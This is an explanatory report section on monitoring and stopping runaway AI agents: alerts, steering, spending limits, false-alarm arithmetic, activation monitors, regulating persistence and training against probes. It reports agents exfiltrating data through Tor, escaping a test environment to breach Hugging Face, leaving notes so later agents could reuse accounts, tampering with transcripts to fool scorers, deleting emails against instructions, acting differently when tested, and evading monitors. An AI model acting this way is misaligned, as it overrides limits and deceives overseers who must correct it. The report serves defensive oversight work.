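An operator can use a signal to alert a person, end the run automatically, or steer the model towards stopping. An alert is the least disruptive because the agent continues while someone investigates, but it works only if that person can respond before the damage is done.

At AISI, a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The accounting agent would have spent most or all of its $50,000 within an hour of a similar alarm.

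A monitor that reads only an agent's text can sometimes raise an early alarm. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses another incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

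Written reasoning can also be misleading. Henry reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found signs of successful tampering, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. In AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These findings support adding a monitor that reads activations, provided it can detect something the text leaves out.

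### Ending the run or steering the agent

An outside program can end a run without the agent's cooperation, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. One of AISI's agents left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to isolate machines and work with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

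Stopping can also leave an action half done. If an agent moves money by subtracting it from one account and adding it to another, a stop between the two changes leaves the balances wrong. An outside program can receive each request before it takes effect, so it can treat the two changes as a single transaction that either finishes or is undone. Steering doesn't control where the agent stops in this way. The model might write a closing message after the first change and report that the transfer is complete, much as the halt vector made a model answer whether or not it had solved the problem.

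Steering may also wear off, since models sometimes recover while researchers are still steering them. In one artificial scenario, Zenity found that steering in almost any direction can make blackmail more likely. Steering a misbehaving agent towards stopping might therefore make its next few actions worse, which is a reason to test for harmful side effects as well as for whether the agent stops.

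An operator who wants an orderly finish could instead tell the agent in plain text to stop and undo any incomplete changes. The program could allow a few more turns, with only the tools needed for cleanup, and then end the run. The turn limit matters because agents don't always obey. Zenity describes an agent that deleted a security researcher's emails despite her instruction to ask for confirmation first.

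### Limits that need no activations

Churchill recommends a spending limit that the software checks before each paid request. With a limit of $500, the accounting agent could have made 150 requests, and the software would have blocked the next one. If the requests were evenly spaced, the block would have come within 36 seconds. Churchill adds that the agent should stop and ask a person for help when it cannot resolve a tool failure.

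The program has to track spending itself. Wiggers notes that cloud billing lags about a day behind agents' spending, so an alert based on the provider's bill would have come far too late for the accounting agent.

A limit on spending or steps applies equally to a futile loop and to a hard task that is about to succeed. It also does little to prevent needless work, since an agent that finishes its task in 20 steps may still use the other 180 it is allowed. An internal signal could save money by stopping the agent before it reaches the limit, and the limit would still protect the operator if the signal failed.

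A forbidden action may use very little of either budget, since deleting a database can take one command. Restricting what the agent can do is more useful here. Churchill suggests letting an accounting agent propose corrections that a person or a second check then applies. AISI has begun adding finer controls on internet access to its cyber exercises, so that safety does not depend on an agent choosing to stay within bounds.

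### When runaways are rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are runaways, and a monitor catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It catches 9 runaways and flags about 100 ordinary runs, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, each runaway found takes about three hours of checking, which may be acceptable.

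Automatically ending every flagged run would stop about 11 good runs for each runaway caught. If each runaway cost $50,000 and the monitor acted early enough to prevent the whole loss, this would be worthwhile as long as losing a good run cost less than about $4,500. An operator might accept even more false alarms for forbidden actions that could do much more harm.

The same monitor would look much better in AISI's exercise, where 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. On average, it would catch about 8 of those 9 runs and raise about 0.3 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms in a test with many runaways is therefore a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

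The 1% false-alarm rate must also apply to a whole run, not to each check. If a monitor checks a run 200 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 87% of ordinary runs at least once. To keep the rate for the whole run at 1%, the rate per check has to be about 0.005%. Checks on successive steps are rarely independent, so the operator has to measure the actual rate on complete runs.

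Screening in two stages can reduce the number of cases people have to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and no others of similar severity.

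This search took place after the runs had ended and covered text rather than activations. A live monitor would need a quick first stage that runs constantly and a slower second stage that examines only what the first one flags. The two stages should also make different kinds of mistake, because the second adds little protection if both accept an agent's false claim that its target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model used invalid reasoning to justify what it did.

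### Monitors already in use

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already runs monitors in production that use tools for translating a model's activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they can supplement other monitors, which may catch cases the tools miss.

Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so for this model the need for monitoring grew as written reasoning became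 less useful for it.

Anthropic designed its production monitors to detect misaligned behaviour, which is closer to detecting a permission signal than a stop signal. Their use therefore doesn't show that a model internally estimates the net value of continuing.

### Regulating persistence

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, September 2025) proposes that regulators limit how persistently an agent may pursue a goal. It describes agency as a combination of three measurable properties: how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences across tasks, how much it operates without human oversight, and how strongly it persists with a goal despite obstacles.

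They propose a slider for each property. To control persistence, an operator would choose a target between −1 and 1. One probe would measure persistence while the agent ran, and another would supply a direction v for steering. At each chosen layer, the software would change the activation h to

h + αv,

adjusting the strength α until the first probe's reading reached the target.

Regulators could use such measurements to require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, or impose a ceiling on all agents. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical validation.

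Later results on steering show that the best directions for reading a property are often poor for controlling it. The proposal allows for this by using separate probes and choosing the layers where steering has the greatest effect on new tasks. But the software still adjusts α according to a reading, which might reach its target without the agent becoming less persistent. A regulator would need to check behaviour too, for example by counting how many times an agent retries a tool that always fails.

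Persistence also differs from the net value of continuing. An agent should persist in the invented state B and stop in the hopeless state C, but lowering its persistence in general would make it more likely to stop in both. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should remain highly persistent for reliability.

A limit on persistence might still help prevent forbidden work. AISI lists persistent pursuit of the goal among the causes of its incident, and an agent that gave up sooner might never have approached the open-source project. But an agent with such a limit would also leave unfinished more of the hard tasks that the operator wants done.

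### Training against the signal

If a developer trains a model to keep a monitor's readings low, the readings may no longer indicate what they did before. Suppose a probe adds two numbers. The first is 1 when the model plans a forbidden action and 0 otherwise, and the second is unrelated to the plan. Training can bring the total to zero by removing the plan, or by changing the second number to −1 and leaving the plan intact, and the monitor's reading is the same in both cases.

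Jayabahu and Adeleke's experiments show that training can separate a reading from the behaviour it once accompanied. Steering their model along the halt vector shortened its thinking, but the version trained to move furthest along that vector thought for longer than the original. They used a single seven-billion-parameter model and were trying to raise a reading rather than suppress a warning. But training a model to lower a warning would leave the rest of the activation just as free to change.

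Training on behaviour instead can change the signal along with the behaviour. For example, when Jiang and colleagues trained on word preferences, the preferred words' scores on the value axis also tended to rise. This is a reason to train a model directly on what it should do and use the monitor's readings only to check the result.

A developer could also accidentally train against a monitor. If a company ends every run the monitor flags and trains its next model on the rest, the bad behaviour left in the training data will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. Choosing among versions of a model by the monitor's readings creates a similar bias. Mistakes can also expose a monitor's source of information to training. For example, a technical error gave Anthropic's reward software access to Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes.

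To check for this, a developer could build a second probe from different data and never use it for training or for choosing between models. The developer could then compare both probes' readings with the model's behaviour in Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 simulated scenarios, which measure how often a model attacks people outside its task. Some recent models hold back when they notice that they are being tested, so the scenarios would have to be realistic enough to avoid being recognised as tests. If training lowers the first probe's readings but leaves the second probe's readings and the attack rate unchanged, the training has spoiled the first probe without improving the model.
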